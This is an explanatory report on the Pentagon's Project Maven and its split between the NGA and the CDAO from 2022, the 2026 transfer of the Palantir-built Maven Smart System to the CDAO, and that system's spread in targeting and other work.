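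The Inspector General recommended that Maven's chief write down the program's procedures for its next owner and for other new technology projects. After a discussion in October 2021, the team supplied a standard operating procedure and an acquisition guide, and the Inspector General closed the recommendation. The Inspector General also recommended that the Pentagon's acquisition office consider adopting Maven's methods more widely. The office agreed, but had not finished its review when the evaluation came out on 6 January 2022. The CDAO opened less than four weeks later, so Maven's written guide came too late to help the JAIC much.

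## How Maven was divided from 2022 and partly moved again in 2026

In 2022 the Pentagon began moving Maven out of the intelligence office that had run it for five years. Most of Maven went to the NGA rather than to the CDAO, which had just absorbed the JAIC.

Accounts of the move often mention only the NGA or only the CDAO. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s flagship AI effort, Project Maven, moves to NGA* (2022) presents the whole program as moving to the NGA in its headline, while a DefenseScoop article on a later reorganization lists Maven among the bodies that the Pentagon merged to form the CDAO. Both are partly right, because Maven's work, money, oversight and software did not all go to the same place.

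### The split of 2022

At a conference in Denver on 25 April 2022, Vice Adm. Robert Sharp, then the NGA's director, announced that the agency would take operational control of Maven's geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) services under President Biden's budget request for fiscal 2023. GEOINT is what analysts learn from imagery and location data. The NGA would get the labeled data, the algorithms, the means of testing them and the platform. The founding team had spent most of its effort building or buying these, so the NGA was getting the core of the original program.

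Mark Munsell, a senior technology official at the NGA, gave reporters the agency's reasons the next day. According to C4ISRNET, he said that most of Maven's work was geospatial and that the NGA had been supplying data to Maven's contractors from the start, so it made sense to find the program "a GEOINT home". The agency also had its own computer-vision projects and wanted to avoid duplication. Munsell told Federal News Network and other reporters that NGA specialists, some with 30 years' experience, would judge how useful Maven's algorithms were and offer the good ones to others who needed them. He promised that work would not pause in the meantime.

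Officials do not seem to have explained publicly why the CDAO did not get all of Maven. The NGA's reasons mostly explain it, since the CDAO was not an imagery agency and was not yet fully operating in April 2022.

In April it was unclear who would get Maven's work on sources other than imagery. DefenseScoop's *Amid a high-stakes transition, questions linger about Project Maven’s future management* reported that in August Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, who oversaw the CDAO, said its new leaders were working with "folks like the Maven community that we've pulled into CDAO". She didn't say how many, but some of Maven's people had evidently joined the CDAO, the JAIC's successor, before the program formally moved.

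Spokespersons for the NGA and the CDAO described more of the plan in September. The geospatial work would go to the NGA by the start of fiscal 2023, on 1 October. The CDAO would keep developing everything else until other "mission partners" were ready for it, and would finish handing it over by fiscal 2025. The Under Secretary for Intelligence would oversee the work after the transition, but how that oversight would work was not yet settled.

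Under this plan, the CDAO would hold its share only temporarily. A month later, however, its deputy chief, Margaret Palmieri, said that the non-geospatial pieces would "stay in the CDAO", according to Breaking Defense's *Continuing resolution the ‘one thing’ keeping CDAO from taking over*. The office would also look at applying Maven's approach to other uses, some of which Palmieri could not discuss. The plan may have changed, or Palmieri may only have meant that the NGA was not getting those pieces. Public accounts do not make clear whether the CDAO had transferred any of them by 2025.

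Maven received $230 million for fiscal 2021, and the Pentagon requested $247 million for 2022, both in the open defense budget. The 2023 request moved the program toward an intelligence agency. Because the budgets of those agencies are classified, Federal News Network could not tell how much the Pentagon wanted for Maven that year.

The handover then missed its date. Congress had not passed a defense budget by 30 September, so the government was running on a continuing resolution, which generally keeps spending as it was the year before. In the previous year's budget, Maven still belonged to the intelligence office. Palmieri said on 25 October that the teams were ready and only the continuing resolution was holding up the formal transition, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components slated to take over Project Maven are engaging ‘frequently’* (2022). An executive board for Maven was due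 to meet that week, with members from the CDAO, the NGA, the Under Secretary's office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies.

Shanahan, by then retired, worried about the handover. He told DefenseScoop that if it failed, people might see Maven as "another fantastic individual siloed project", which would be a bad sign for AI in the rest of the government. He became more hopeful over several conversations because he had heard that the NGA's new director, Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, had made Maven "his priority project". Shanahan did not mind if Whitworth renamed Maven.

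### The NGA's own Maven

NGA kept the Maven name. NGA Maven became a program of record on 7 November 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023). A program of record has its own line in the defense budget and the department's five-year plan. The agency first spent nine months on requirements, documents and approvals. It then used the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of Pentagon purchasing rules for software that changes often, so the program could have formal status without moving as slowly as a shipbuilding program.

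In September 2024, DoD OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2024) announced that the inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NGA would assess how effectively the NGA had integrated Maven into its operations and put the technology into military use. The evaluation was to be the most direct check on Shanahan's worry. DefenseScoop's detailed coverage of Maven in the spring of 2026 mentions no findings, which suggests that the inspectors general had not published any by then.

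### How the Maven Smart System outgrew imagery

Maven's most successful product, the Maven Smart System (MSS), had meanwhile moved well beyond imagery analysis. This software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, shows information from many sources, possible targets and courses of action on one screen. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a case study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, gives a good public account of how MSS developed. Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), led a team that interviewed people from the corps, the intelligence office and the contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. The team also watched one exercise.

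The Army had first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with Maven. Cukor, who had long wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations, found better partners in the 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice. Its AI specialist for artillery, Col. Joe O'Callaghan, led work to adapt MSS to the whole process of finding a target and firing on it.

MSS takes in data from satellites and other sensors, and its computer vision highlights images for an analyst to review. Once someone chooses a target, the software sends the strike request up the chain of command for approval and then to a unit that can fire. After the strike, analysts use it to record the damage. Probasco found that without MSS, soldiers did this work by hand, and the Army staff who coordinate artillery had no easy access to satellite images.

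The corps refined the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with basic simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, and company engineers sat with the soldiers to teach them the software and hear their complaints. Soldiers once noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy falling. At least 21 software and AI companies took part.

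Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the Iraq war targeting cell that many people consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps used about 20 people, while the Iraq cell had more than two thousand. However, this hundredfold reduction compares an exercise with a war, and Probasco gives no speeds or error rates for either cell. Better networks would also have saved a lot of labor since the Iraq war, even without AI. The true saving from MSS is probably less than a hundredfold, but even a much smaller saving could be very attractive to a commander.

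Turning an intelligence project into an artillery tool also caused friction, because intelligence officials had planned to spend Maven's money on analysis and some of it now went to the corps. MSS had expanded beyond Maven's intelligence charter. It was also becoming a poor fit for the NGA, which analyzes imagery, because MSS was used to choose weapons and approve strikes.

By 2024 the CDAO and the NGA were both responsible for MSS. Probasco's interviewees said some of the money for developing it came from the CDAO, even though part of the original Maven was now the NGA's program of record. That May the CDAO awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million to take MSS from prototype to production, with a first order of $153 million, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's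 ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. The NGA still administered the system and held the authority to approve its use on military networks.

The two Mavens are easy to confuse because they were connected. In 2024 Palantir described NGA Maven as providing the cloud infrastructure, software and AI behind the CDAO's part in Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's plan to link all its sensors, weapons and commanders. Roughly, NGA Maven develops AI that finds things in imagery, and commanders use those findings in MSS together with other data.

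### The memo of March 2026

Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg tried to bring MSS into one organization with a four-page memo of 9 March 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), he ordered the NGA's administration, oversight and support of MSS to move to a program office in the CDAO. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would take over the power to authorize the system on military networks, because the CDAO had reported to that office since August 2025. Before then, it had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary (CDAO, 2025).

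Feinberg wanted MSS to be a program of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. He also ordered all MSS contracts to move to an existing Army agreement and the Army to manage purchasing under it. He set almost two dozen tasks in all, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The research office could change the dates if a task would harm what troops were getting.

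The memo dealt with MSS and did not change the NGA's own program. Katrina Manson, whose book on Maven had just come out, told DefenseScoop that in theory nothing would change for NGA Maven, though she intended to check. Asked about the transfer, the NGA referred questions to the Pentagon, which declined to answer, citing operational security.

| | Before the split | 2022 plan and its results | March 2026 memo |
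|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery work | Maven team in the intelligence office | NGA | NGA, apparently unchanged |
| Other intelligence work | Maven team | CDAO, at least until fiscal 2025 | Current owner unclear |
| Money | Open research line for Maven | NGA's classified budget, with CDAO money for MSS | A dedicated budget line for MSS |
| Oversight | Under Secretary for Intelligence | Under Secretary for Intelligence | For MSS, the CDAO under Research and Engineering |
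| MSS | Maven team | NGA administers it, CDAO contracts with Palantir | CDAO administers it, Army manages the contracts |

Feinberg moved responsibility for the software, but probably not ownership of it. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, describes MSS as government-owned. But Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, has called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". The Marine Corps gets access through licenses, which fits Stanley's description better.

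Stanley had led Project Maven in the intelligence office, where he arrived in late 2021. He is the second former head of Maven, after Shanahan, to run the Pentagon's central AI office, and this time a large part of Maven moved there too.

The CDAO may not keep MSS. Feinberg also asked for a plan to speed up CJADC2. The plan was to cover whether CJADC2 needed its own program office and whether that office should take over MSS permanently.

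### Whether formal status would help

Feinberg argued that a program of record would give MSS the "stable funding and resourcing" it needed for sustained development, along with rigorous testing and clear accountability. Probasco's case study offers some support for this, since some companies had worked on MSS before they had a signed contract, or at a loss, which a small company cannot do for long. Northern Command, which defends the U.S. homeland, welcomed the change and expected no disruption.

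Probasco also saw a benefit in making Maven a program of record, because the military services tend to put off training and maintenance until a program has formal status. But she did not think the change was necessary, and she worried that it would "squash the innovation". She thought Maven had succeeded "because it has very little structure" and would not have grown as it did if the Pentagon had made the change earlier.

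The history of MSS supports her last point. Cukor and O'Callaghan could turn an intelligence tool into an artillery tool because their contracts were flexible and they set goals instead of fixed requirements. A formal program funded for intelligence analysis would have struggled to make that change. By 2026, though, MSS had an established purpose and, as of January, about 50,000 users. Troops who rely on software in war need steady training, and the software needs steady testing and repairs, so the case for stable funding was now stronger than the case for flexibility.

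A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon could be locked into Palantir for a decade if MSS became the main platform for command and control. Stable funding would make that more likely because commands would have less reason to look for an alternative.

### How much of the move was complete by late 2026

By November 2026 the CDAO was running MSS, but the Pentagon had not publicly confirmed that it had met the rest of Feinberg's deadline.

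DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported in August that Army Col. Molly Solsbury had taken charge of the program inside the CDAO. The Pentagon had also asked for more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to expand access to MSS. But an official said the department was still evaluating "programmatic options" for command and control, which suggests that the program was not yet settled.

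On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described program-of-record status as something Feinberg had ordered. Two months later, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) said MSS was "anchored under" Stanley's office and again mentioned the order without reporting that anyone had completed it. Neither article says whether the contracts had reached the Army. The CDAO most likely took over the daily running of MSS while the formal steps were either late or finished without an announcement.

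MSS kept spreading after the transfer. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September that it had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January. The Marine Corps had limited it to certain units and the military's secret network, but from 1 October opened it to all commands on any network they were authorized to use. Stanley said MSS had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and that the department was extending it to supply chains, force readiness and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

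This growth is a weak test of Probasco's worry, because Mazol attributed it to the war with Iran. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits MSS with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures measure how fast the military struck targets, but not how often it chose the right ones.

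On 13 November the department announced that the CDAO was now the Super Intelligence Office, according to *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), Newsroom America's account of the official release. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The department said existing programs would continue without interruption and listed MSS among those the office supports, so the renaming did not move MSS again.

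It did make the office less transparent. The redesigned website lists only Stanley and one deputy. An anonymous source told Vincent that Solsbury was no longer the program's director, and Pentagon spokespersons would not say who was.
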